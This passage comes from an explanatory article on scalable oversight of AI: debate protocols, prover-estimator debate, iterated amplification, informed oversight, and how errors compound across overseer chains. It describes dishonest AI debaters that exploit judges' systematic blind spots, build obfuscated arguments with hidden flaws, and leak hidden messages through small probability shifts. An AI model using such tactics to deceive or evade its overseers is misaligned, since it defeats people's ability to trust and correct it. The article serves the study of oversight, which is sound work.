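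The theorems also describe perfect play, and training falls short of that. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then lose to a system that starts lying again. They suggest training against a range of earlier opponents, but know of no theory that guarantees stable training. A stronger system could tell lies that a weaker opponent cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides keeps them evenly matched, although one side may still benefit from speaking first or last.

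### A judge with a blind spot

The engineer's 99 per cent chance of a correct verdict depended on her mistakes being random. Suppose instead that she wrongly believes cracks never grow in very cold air, and that 10 of the 1,024 flights are very cold. She judges all the other flights correctly, so she is still right about 99 per cent of the steps.

A dishonest defender now puts its false figures in the cold flights, writing zero growth where the crack grew. The challenger correctly names one of them, but the engineer sees nothing wrong with zero growth in a cold flight and approves an unsafe bracket. When the defender is honest, the challenger steers the debate to a cold flight, which is possible because ten choices between halves are enough to reach any of the 1,024 flights. The correct figure there shows some growth, and the engineer mistakes it for an error and rejects a sound argument.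 She gets both debates wrong, although she would judge 99 per cent of the steps correctly.

The same thing happens if her blind spots are of many unknown kinds, scattered over 1 per cent of steps. A 1,024-step argument then has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of avoiding them all, the same as her chance of checking every step without a mistake. The debaters probably know where her blind spots are, because the theorems assume that they can predict human judgments, and training rewards them for doing so.

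*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argues that a low average error rate among human judges does not make a debate safe. People may be right on nearly all the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can lead them to unusual questions that they mostly get wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors.

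Irving has described debate as a faster way to evaluate a large calculation that would otherwise require people to follow every branch. If people's judgments are biased, the full calculation may be unsafe, and in that case a debate that reproduces it perfectly will be unsafe too. Irving and colleagues had earlier suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, but this helps only if the judges don't share the same mistaken belief.

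As a partial remedy, the UK institute's post proposes letting the challenger overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1 per cent at most. The challenger has to fix in advance the rule that picks out those questions. If both sides have unlimited power, the defender can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of human mistakes of that size.

This would protect the engineer from the false figures for cold flights, but it would defeat the honest version of the argument too, because every step is necessary and the challenger needs to overrule only one. The defender would need separate support for its conclusion, such as tests on similar brackets. The remedy therefore lowers the limit on what she can approve, and somebody has to decide what share of her answers to leave open to challenge. A commenter on the post suggests raising the share until it starts to block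 useful work, then lowering it a little. That would base the level of protection on how much blocked work developers will tolerate rather than on how often she is wrong.

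## When nobody can point to the faulty step

In the debate about the cracked bracket, the challenger knew the true length of the crack at every midpoint, so it could tell which half of the argument to attack. Often a challenger has no such advantage. It may have excellent reasons to think a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Researchers call an argument an "obfuscated argument" if it contains an error neither side can locate, although each part looks fine.

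### People playing the debaters

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes tests of debate that OpenAI researchers ran in late 2019 with people playing the AI systems. Two debaters who understood physics argued in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

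In free-form debates, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and asked new ones to distract from their weak points. The researchers therefore made each side support its answer with two to four short claims, moved the debate on to one disputed claim at a time, and let the last and narrowest dispute decide the winner. Dishonest debaters then used vague wording and later said they had meant whatever suited them. Cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, dealt with much of this. Because people can't be copied, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

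One way of cheating survived these changes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, but a debater who doesn't know where the error is can commit to every detail in advance and answer every question consistently.

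To build such an argument, the debater picks a claim that sounds like something an honest expert would say, and that is about as likely to be true as false if the debater's answer is wrong. The debater then asserts both the claim and that it implies the answer. Suppose a system wants the engineer to approve an unsafe rib. The system says that the stress at the inner corner stays below the alloy's limit, and that if it does, the rib is safe. Because the rib is unsafe, one of these statements must be false, but an opponent that thinks the corner stress is as likely to be above the limit as below it can only guess which. The system can then split each statement in the same way. Barnes and Christiano show with formal logic that exactly one of the resulting claims is false, however often this is done. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each with less than a 1 per cent chance of being the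 false one.

The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in their physics arguments. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people can build such arguments than that no expert could find the errors in them.

### One false subclaim in a hundred

Suppose a dishonest system supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither the system nor its challenger can tell which. The challenger is sure that the conclusion is false, perhaps because it has seen thousands of similar designs fail, but the rules require it to attack one subclaim, so it picks one at random. In 99 debates out of 100, the judge examines a true subclaim and the system wins.

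The challenger could tell the judge that something is wrong somewhere, but a dishonest challenger could say the same about a sound argument with 100 true subclaims. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one side that says a flaw is unlikely, another that says it is likely, and a step that looks right when she checks it. If one of the 100 subclaims is false, she would have to check 95 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, which is almost the whole argument.

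One of Barnes and Christiano's examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A liar who says it is prime can choose some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The challenger knows that one of these claims is false, but if it could reliably tell which, it could factor the number, which nobody has done. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since the honest side could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They saw no such warning sign in the physics arguments.

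Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. An expert who knows the answer from years of experience may have to explain it to a layperson as a long chain of small claims. When Barnes and Christiano mapped honest arguments for two of the physics questions, one had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The widest disagreement over any final claim was between nearly 100 per cent and 96 per cent confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

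The defender also cannot always write out every step for a checker. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the version of an argument that people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw when the argument was wrong. This is true of arguments that are small enough, or robust enough to fail only when they have many flaws. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

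### Letting the challenger be unsure

*Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) introduced a new protocol, changes what the challenger has to do. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the estimator, never has to name a faulty step. It only gives probabilities, starting with the probability that the main claim is true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out a corrected version, in which each round goes as follows:

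1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule turns the marks into a verdict on the current claim. The prover gains if the verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
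5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim herself, and her decision replaces the random draw. With a verdict of 1 for true and 0 for false, the prover's reward in each round is

stake × direction × (verdict − estimator's probability),

where the direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The prover also gets a small opening prize if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's opening probability.

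In the earlier example of a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, the estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0, and the prover challenges this as too low. The estimator then gives each subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true, on the grounds that exactly one is false and it could equally well be any of them. The prover gains nothing, because these estimates are consistent with the opening probability of 0: one subclaim is always false, and that makes the conclusion false.

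The prover now has to pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's 99 per cent is too high or too low. Suppose the stake is 1 and the prover picks a subclaim at random and says "too low". If the judge finds the subclaim true, which happens 99 times in 100, the prover gains 0.01. If she finds it false, the prover loses 0.99. Its average gain is zero, and the same is true if it says "too high". Under the old rules the liar won 99 debates out of 100. Now its inability to tell the subclaims apart hurts it too, because it can gain on average only by knowing something about the error that the estimator's probabilities leave out.

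Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always give probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth, on average over the questions. The proof starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely, then corrects any pattern in its mistakes that the prover could detect. The number of corrections is limited, and when they stop, the prover has at most a tiny advantage in telling the estimates from the truth. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but only by a bounded factor.

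This proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one, because the corrections require the true answers. The bound on the estimator's work also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 32,768 for 5 subclaims and has 91 digits for 100, so a real prover would have to split its argument into a few parts at a time.

The prover and the estimator must also know much the same things. A reader of the 2025 post asked what would happen if only the prover knew where the flaw was. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator has no defence against.

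### What stability demands of an argument

An honest prover may face a lying estimator. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, but the estimator again gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and says that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover can pick any subclaim, say "too low", and gain 0.01 when the judge finds it true. But if the estimator had said the conclusion was true, the prover would have received the opening prize.

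That prize depends on ρ (rho), a number the designers choose. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last, so the opening prize is 1/ρ² in a debate with a single split. If ρ is 4, the estimator loses 0.0625 by telling the truth and only 0.01 by lying. It will lie, and an honest prover will earn hardly more than a dishonest one.

The protocol can therefore reliably reward only arguments that small errors cannot overturn. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's estimate is off by at most ε, the chance of a wrong verdict on the main claim is at most ρ × ε. The table compares four arguments with 100 subclaims.

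| Subclaims needed for the conclusion | Subclaims that are true | How many must be false to overturn it | Error per true subclaim that can hide this | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| At least 60 | 61 | 2 | 3.3% | 30.5 |
| At least 60 | 80 | 21 | 26% | 3.8 |
| At least 60 | 100 | 41 | 41% | 2.4 |

When 80 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs 60, an estimator that denies the conclusion must claim that 21 of the 80, chosen at random, are false. That lowers the probability it gives each one to about 74 per cent, and the prover earns 0.26 by picking any of the 80. The estimator now loses more by falsely denying the conclusion than by conceding the prize of 0.0625.

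The designers could set ρ to 100 so that the protocol also accepted arguments in which every subclaim has to be true. The opening prize would then shrink to 0.0001, a very weak training signal. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't avoid this. Each halving has a ρ of 2, so over the seven halvings needed for 128 subclaims, the ρ values multiply to 128.

The original theorem had an error because it defined stability by each subclaim's probability given the subclaims before it. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability, as in the table. Neither version needs stability to protect the judge from false answers, since a lying prover gains almost nothing on average even without it, but without stability true answers also go unrewarded.

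Code review shows how an honest prover might respond. Reviewers often cannot find a bug by reading, but they can guess from the structure of the code where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. By supplying many tests, a prover can persuade an estimator that is unsure about each of them. If the prover instead puts everything into one very large function, the estimator will assign low probabilities, and the prover will have no way to show that they are wrong.

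### Checking where a lie would have to be

Li and colleagues published a protocol in October 2026 that covers the same class of stable arguments. The challenger either objects that an argument is too sensitive to errors or checks a subclaim at random. It no longer has to estimate anything, and only needs to understand how the argument fits together so that it can give more weight to the subclaims that matter more.

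Suppose a system concludes that a rib is sound because a load simulation is correct and at least two of three vibration tests are valid. Its four subclaims are that the simulation is correct and that each test is valid. If the conclusion is false, either the simulation is wrong or at least two of the tests are invalid. The challenger gives the simulation a weight of 1 and each test a weight of one half, so any set of errors that overturns the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The weights add up to 2.5, which is the argument's ρ. The challenger picks a subclaim at random in proportion to its weight, so it picks the simulation 40 per cent of the time and each test 20 per cent of the time. If the conclusion is false, the challenger has at least a 40 per cent chance of picking a false subclaim, even without knowing anything about ribs.

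The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, its guarantee holds for each question, and enough repeated debates will almost certainly catch any wrong answer. The earlier guarantee holds only on average, so a trained system could still be wrong about a small share of questions. Second, following the rules honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, so developers would have to keep retraining the estimator as the prover changed. Li and colleagues expect the new protocol's equilibrium to be much easier to train for.

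They also address whether stability is necessary, a question Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open. Their limit on methods that can only ask for human judgments implies that such methods need it. If every split has a ρ of at least some value and there are d levels, the number of judgments must grow at least in proportion to ρ^d. A better protocol might use the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the prover. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but leave open whether some weaker kind of access would help.

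### True evidence with a second purpose

These protocols aim at the right verdict, but a debater arguing for that verdict may have many ways to do so, and it can choose among them for reasons of its own. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Without saying anything false, a debater that also wants to blame neglected maintenance can win the correct verdict by describing the rusted bolts, which hint at neglect, and leaving out a badly designed joint.

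Holland and colleagues' theorem concerns the 2023 protocol in which the defender states probabilities. Both sides estimate these from samples, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. A defender can use this tolerance to send a message by raising every probability slightly if a hidden fact is true and lowering it slightly if not. The theorem shows that small enough shifts hardly affect the defender's chance of winning, while the information about the hidden fact grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift.

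In a short debate this leak is tiny. In the least sensitive case covered by the theorem, the permitted shifts are smaller than 1 in 2,400, so it would take millions of steps for them to reveal much. A program can also leak the hidden fact by choosing between equally correct answers, which requires no tolerance for error. In another example, a program searches a list for any marked entry. If it looks in one half of the list slightly more often when the hidden fact is true, every answer it returns is still correct, but the half each answer comes from is a clue to that fact.

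The researchers propose letting the challenger object to the average error over a run of steps as well as to single errors. In their analysis, a defender whose shifts are large enough for this test to detect wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased defender with a true claim wins at least 3 times in 5. The judge has to check more steps, and the test catches only a bias that persists in one direction.

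The theorem is about how much a transcript reveals, not what a judge comes to believe, so it does not show that debaters could steer people. If they could, the engineer's pass rates would not show it, because she would still endorse sound steps and reject unsound ones. She might also come to believe that a supplier's steel was to blame, and act on that belief in a later decision that nobody debates.

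### Which sound steps are still out of reach

An engineer who uses these protocols can accept few unsound steps, but she will also reject sound steps that the system can support only with fragile arguments. There is therefore still a limit on which steps she can endorse, though it now depends more on the kind of evidence available than on what she could follow unaided.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law, to be stable. Mathematical proofs are not stable, but a program like Lean can check them, so the researchers suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. The crack calculation is not stable either, but it is short enough to write out in full, so cross-examination can handle it. That leaves long, informal arguments in which every step has to hold. Safety arguments are often like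 this, because a bracket fails at its weakest point and one bug can be enough to let an attacker into a program.

An argument of this sort can become stable if its conclusion has independent support. The engineer could accept the lopsided rib based on a simulation, tests on samples and the record of similar parts, so that no single mistake would matter much. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved, for their original protocol, that a stable version of an argument exists whenever its basic claims have enough independent evidence. But they note that a judge may be unable to tell whether the evidence is independent. For example, three simulations that use the same wrong figure for the alloy's strength will all be wrong.

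Training with these rules could also change what the system proposes. If it earns a reward for a rib only by justifying it in several ways, it will learn to favor ribs that can be justified in several ways. This might be an acceptable drawback for a part on which lives depend. It would be a more serious one in research, where a good idea may rest on one long and delicate line of thought.

Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but did not think it solved her original examples. She had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to tell those arguments from honest ones that are equally long and fragile. For example, the proof that a primality test works is fragile, but debaters who understand it could quickly spot a false lemma, so their failure to find one is good evidence that there is none. A protocol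 that could show a judge when debaters have this understanding would let the judge endorse many more sound steps, but nobody has designed one yet. The researcher Jacob Pfau asked why she thought the result should not change people's minds much. He expected that most people who knew of the problem had not realised a protocol could keep out false answers in this way.

How serious this problem is depends largely on how often AI systems know something true that they can support only with a fragile argument. Barnes thinks examples are easy to find but may be rare, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Pfau suggests a test in which the debaters, but not the judge, can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and they argue about whether that proof uses another theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different, correct proof,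 so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like. If honest debaters still won nearly always, the limit set by stability would be less worrying.

Irving thinks that most later experiments on debate were too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wants experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and to aim for very high reliability instead of a statistically significant improvement on a baseline. Such an experiment would need to measure how often a dishonest debater can hide an error from an equally able opponent, and how often an honest debater with a true answer can find a stable argument for it.

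The estimator in the theorem can exist without ordinary training ever finding it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model as prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text, and larger models decided the final claims. The two trained models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. This is weak evidence against the protocol, because such small models struggle with the task, and the researchers trained the estimator to match known answers instead of playing the game in the theorem. A test with much more capable models would be needed to learn whether training finds the theorem's estimator.

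## Overseers built from many AI calls

Instead of relying on an opponent to expose a bad step, as debate does, other methods make the overseer more capable. The overseer splits a hard judgment into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI system she already trusts, and combines their answers. With this help she trains a stronger system, and copies of that system help her judge the next one. After several rounds, almost everything she knows about a proposed step comes from systems approved in earlier rounds of the same process.

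### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out the best-known version, iterated amplification. They designed it for tasks that no person can perform or judge alone, such as planning a city's transport system. The training repeats these steps:

1. A person takes a question and asks a copy of the current model a smaller question that would help her answer it.
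2. She reads the reply, asks another small question, and after a fixed number of these answers the original question.
3. A second model learns to imitate her part of the work, which is choosing the small questions and combining the replies. It can then work through far more questions than she could.
4. The main model learns to give, in one go, the answer that the whole team reached.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and the model learns to answer only the questions she can answer alone. Its answers to those questions then help her with slightly harder ones, which the model learns to answer too. Even if ten copies of the model working together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model can still learn from them.

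Christiano and colleagues tested this on five puzzles, with a hand-written program in the person's place. In one puzzle, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to say where an item will be after up to 63 moves. The program can look up a single move. To find an item's position after 20 moves, it asks a copy of the model where the item will be after 10, then asks where an item starting from there will be after 10 more. The model learned all five puzzles, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. All five puzzles can be split cleanly into simpler questions, so these results do not show whether people can split real problems.

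The splitting happens only during training. The finished model answers directly and may reach its answers by a quite different route.

### One rib, two levels down

Suppose the system designing the bracket proposes the lopsided rib, and the engineer has copies of a model she already trusts with smaller questions. She asks two copies, and each asks two more. The numbers are invented. MPa (megapascals) is a unit of stress.

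| Who answers | The question | Replies it received | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A1 | What is the highest stress in the rib during vibration? | None | 90 MPa, at the inner corner |
| Copy A2 | How much repeated stress can this alloy bear? | None | 120 MPa |
| Copy A | Will the rib survive years of vibration? | 90 MPa and 120 MPa | Yes, with a quarter of the alloy's strength to spare |
| Copy B1 | Which machine can cut this shape? | None | The milling machine in the main workshop |
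| Copy B2 | Is that machine free? | None | Yes, from Monday |
| Copy B | Can the factory make the rib? | The milling machine, and Monday | Yes, from Monday |
| The engineer | Is this rib a good next step? | The answers of A and B | 8 out of 10 |

Working alone, the engineer rated the rib 3 because she could not see how it carries the load. She still can't see that after reading the two one-sentence answers, but they give her a reason to approve the rib, and the model in training learns to give such ribs an 8.

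Suppose the alloy can bear 120 MPa only when its surface is polished. The milling machine leaves a rough surface, where cracks start more easily and the limit is 80 MPa, so the rib will crack. Copy A2 gave the usual figure for the alloy because nothing in its task pointed to milling. Copy B1 had the information about milling but was not asked about strength, so the engineer still reads the same two sentences as before.

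She could have caught the mistake by asking whether the way the factory makes the rib affects its strength, but only if she had thought to ask. Leike and colleagues also warn that if the overseer leaves out one aspect of the work when she splits up the judgment, the system in training may do anything with that aspect. They suggest having one model propose how to split the question and another look for what the split leaves out.

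The engineer could also have asked the copies for their evidence. People relied sensibly on this kind of help in the fact-checking experiments of Jain and colleagues. If she had seen the source of the 120 MPa figure, she might have noticed the word "polished". But reading the evidence for every answer would bring back the work that splitting was meant to save. If every question splits into three, there are 59,049 small questions at the tenth level.

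### A person who consults copies of herself

Christiano describes an ideal limit of this process, called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers each of her questions exactly as she would if she had the same machine. She is in effect consulting copies of herself, who consult further copies.

Christiano offered HCH as his most precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment, though he thought it had plenty of problems. HCH resembles the ideal overseer in DeepMind's programme, but its definition specifies that the extra knowledge comes from more thinking by the same person. An engineer who consulted 59,049 copies of herself would still not know a fact about the alloy that none of them could look up or work out.

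He did not know whether a real system built this way could make full use of its underlying AI model. He also saw a conflict between ability and safety. A cautious person who refuses to act on answers she finds strange will get less out of her copies, but the result is more likely to reflect what she wants.

Leike and colleagues apply a similar idea to rewards in recursive reward modelling, which uses assistants trained on easier tasks to help people judge harder ones. For example, a person training a system to write fantasy novels would otherwise have to read every draft to the end. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, which are all easier tasks than writing a novel.

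Leike and colleagues mostly have the person judge finished results, but she could use the same AI help to judge single steps. They also suggest using real-world results to check whether she has split a judgment well. Doing so would bring back the incentives that MONA is meant to remove from approval.

### The argument by induction

Leike and colleagues compare the case for trusting such a chain of overseers to a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for the number 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next.

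People can judge the first system directly because it is weak. If a system in the chain is trustworthy, then a person working with many copies of it is also trustworthy, and this team is more capable than one copy. The team trains a new system that is more capable than one copy but less capable than the team, so the team understands the new system's proposals well enough to judge them, and the new system learns to be trustworthy. The same reasoning then applies to the next system.

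*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his ideas, compares this to two steps forward and one step back. The team goes well beyond the old system, and the new system achieves only part of that gain. Christiano stresses that the gap between the best trusted system and the one in training therefore always stays small.

Under this argument, the engineer needs to understand why the arrangement produces good answers, but she doesn't need to understand the rib. Similarly, a reader of the Riemann proof needs to understand why the checking programs are reliable. But those programs come with proofs of what they can accept, whereas each stage of the induction depends on claims that nobody has proved.

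The FAQ proposes starting with a question-answering system that gets little time to think, so that people could recognise anything dangerous it did. Shlegeris guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and a leading critic of the approach, would reply that building even this first system would require a very powerful learning method, which might already be dangerous.

### Being more capable is not the same as being informed

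An overseer can be more capable than the system she judges and still lack information the system has. Researchers call the task of closing this gap informed oversight. *Informed oversight*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes it as a serious obstacle. A system trained on an overseer's ratings has an incentive to do its best work only if it cannot predict where those ratings are wrong.

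Suppose the system knowingly copies its rib from another company's patent. The engineer and her assistants could understand the design completely and still not know it was copied unless they searched every patent, so they would rate the rib as highly as an original one.

Christiano's answer is to let the overseer see how the system reached its proposal. For example, a model that explains the system's decisions could use the same internal parameters as the system, which would give it access to the same information. The FAQ adds that training should reward the system for answering detailed questions about its reasons. It says that the answers are not guaranteed to match the system's real reasoning, and that explaining arbitrary reasoning is a major open problem.

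Thorough questioning takes a lot of resources, so the FAQ proposes doing it at random and punishing any deception harshly. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* develops the idea for cases where even a careful overseer would rarely notice deception. If there are a million patents, the overseer could pick one at random and compare it with the rib. She would catch the copying one time in a million, so a penalty of more than a million times what the system gains by copying would make copying a net loss on average.

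Saunders assumes that someone can describe a set of hints that always includes one that would expose the deception. Such a set is easy to describe for patents but hard to describe for deception that nobody has imagined. The system must also correctly account for the penalty, even though it might never receive it in training.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2018 Yudkowsky published a long criticism of Christiano's approach, with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky accepted for the sake of argument that each member of the team might be trustworthy, and asked why that would make the team trustworthy.

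Yudkowsky borrowed an idea from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering letters in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. The replies make sense, but the man's own opinions cannot affect them because he doesn't know what the letters say. Yudkowsky thought a large team of short-lived copies could be in the same position.

His example was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error. He imagined helpers who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop. He did not see how a chain of them could invent the method unless they were carrying out the steps of a larger program without understanding it. In that case, even well-meaning helpers could not tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

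The FAQ gives a smaller example. A person wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers suggests raising the number of views, and another group does so by counting every view three times. None of the helpers means any harm, but the second group doesn't know what the number is for. The mistake about the polished alloy is similar, although no number was false in that case.

Christiano replied that he was not claiming trustworthy parts always make a trustworthy whole. In his view, a system becomes harmful because something in it optimises for the wrong thing, so he aimed to make helpers more capable by combining them in ways that don't introduce such optimisation. He agreed that a team of well-meaning helpers could still carry out harmful optimisation, in which case the approach would have gained nothing. He thought the underlying disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can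 be divided into parts, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

Yudkowsky's other main worry was what gets lost when the new model learns from the team. An exact imitation of a good person would be as good as she is, but an imitation that only looks the same to a human observer might differ in any way the observer cannot detect. He compared this to a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. People can easily test whether it solves the puzzle, but would struggle to confirm that it isn't also using the computer's memory to send out phone signals.

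Christiano did not expect perfect imitation either. He relied on informed oversight to reveal hidden side effects, and on separate methods to prevent rare but disastrous behaviour. He said that if either proved impossible, he would largely conclude his approach was doomed. His answer to Yudkowsky therefore depends on solving the problem that allows the copied rib to go undetected.

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when the top of the chain needs an idea that no member can hold. Much engineering doesn't require such an idea. A competent engineer could understand every part of the case for the lopsided rib if she had the time. Splitting the judgment saves her time, and the main risk is that she or her copies forget to connect two parts. But process supervision most needs help with steps such as AlphaGo's Move 37, whose value people could not see at all, and the objection is harder to answer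 for those steps.

### How errors build up

Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes at one level lead to larger mistakes at the next. That depends on how the overseer combines the copies' answers and whether anything corrects the mistakes.

In the simplest case, each new system is 1 per cent less reliable than the overseer that trained it. Reliability then falls to about 90 per cent after 10 levels (0.99 to the power of 10) and about 37 per cent after 100.

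Splitting makes this worse if every part has to be right. Suppose each answer depends on three smaller answers from the level below, and the overseer or the training adds a mistake 1 per cent of the time. Then

reliability at one level = 0.99 × (reliability at the level below)³.

One possible correction is to ask three copies each small question and take the majority answer. The last column of the table assumes that the copies' mistakes are unrelated.

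| Level | 1 per cent lost at each level | Three smaller answers must all be right | The same, with a majority vote on each smaller answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% | 99% |
| 5 | 95% | 30% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | almost 0% | 99% |

With voting, the error rate settles at about 1.1 per cent, however many levels follow, so in principle a long chain of imperfect overseers can be almost as reliable as a single one. Voting requires nine answers at each step instead of three.

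But copies of the same model tend to share mistakes, and voting does not correct a mistake that most of the copies make. Three copies that all use the figure for polished metal will agree on 120 MPa. In this example, voting stops errors from growing only if the copies share fewer than about a sixth of their mistakes. Voting can also increase errors on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If each copy is wrong 90 per cent of the time and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the majority of three is wrong 97 per cent of the time.

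Christiano proposed a more careful version in which three copies discuss a decision, each suggests an action, and they vote on which suggestions are acceptable. It works if the sound copies can recognise good suggestions better than chance, and if a faulty copy isn't much cleverer than the others. He thought that if no such method worked, cascading failures could well prevent anyone from building a powerful, trustworthy system out of weak ones.

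The FAQ gives another answer to the worry that instructions will become distorted after 100 levels of delegation. It accepts that they would, and therefore proposes that each system be extremely cautious about whether it is being helpful and ask its overseer whenever it is unsure what she would approve of. Christiano expects such caution to be easy to teach and to reinforce itself, because a cautious system will try to find out how it might be going wrong. He concedes that he might be mistaken about this, and that he would be far more pessimistic if he were. Asking when unsure would not have prevented the error in the rib example, because none of the copies was unsure.

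In the puzzles of Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell only slightly with each level, perhaps partly because the program could check some answers easily. In a puzzle about the shortest route through a network, it took two suggestions for the first stop, confirmed that each was connected to the starting point, and used an AI call to find which was closer to the destination. A wrong suggestion often failed one of these tests. Few answers about a research plan or a safety case could be tested this way.

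### Splitting judgments in practice

In 2021 OpenAI researchers used a similar arrangement to train a version of GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until one short text covered the book. People rated each summary by comparing it with the text it summarised, so they did not have to read the book. The results were usually sensible but matched the quality of summaries written by people for only about 5 per cent of books. If an early summary leaves out an important detail, later ones cannot recover it, and a rater who sees only the summaries cannot tell that it is missing.

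Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested splitting questions into smaller ones on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. A Gemini model split each question, answered the smaller ones it was confident about, and left the rest for a person, who could also edit the model's answers. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

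| | Without help | With the split question |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions that the model got wrong when working alone | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans, described in detail | 89.7% | 84.9% |

The small overall gain came with a large loss on the questions that the model got wrong, where people were most needed. On the unsafe plans, the rate at which people passed unsound steps rose from about 10 to about 15 per cent. They also approved more of the safe plans, so they judged those more accurately.

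Shi and colleagues describe these as comparisons between conditions and do not claim that the help caused the differences. But they found a likely reason for the differences, which is that people were mostly reviewing the model's conclusions, as the engineer did when she read two sentences about the rib. On one set of questions about culture, the model filled in the answers to 96 per cent of the smaller questions, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it left nothing for the person to answer. The experiment is a weaker test of amplification itself, because in amplification the person chooses the smaller questions and training continues for many rounds.

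### How far a weaker overseer can reach

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They then rated each model in each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare skill. A player's chance of winning is

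1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400)),

so a player 400 points behind wins about 1 game in 11.

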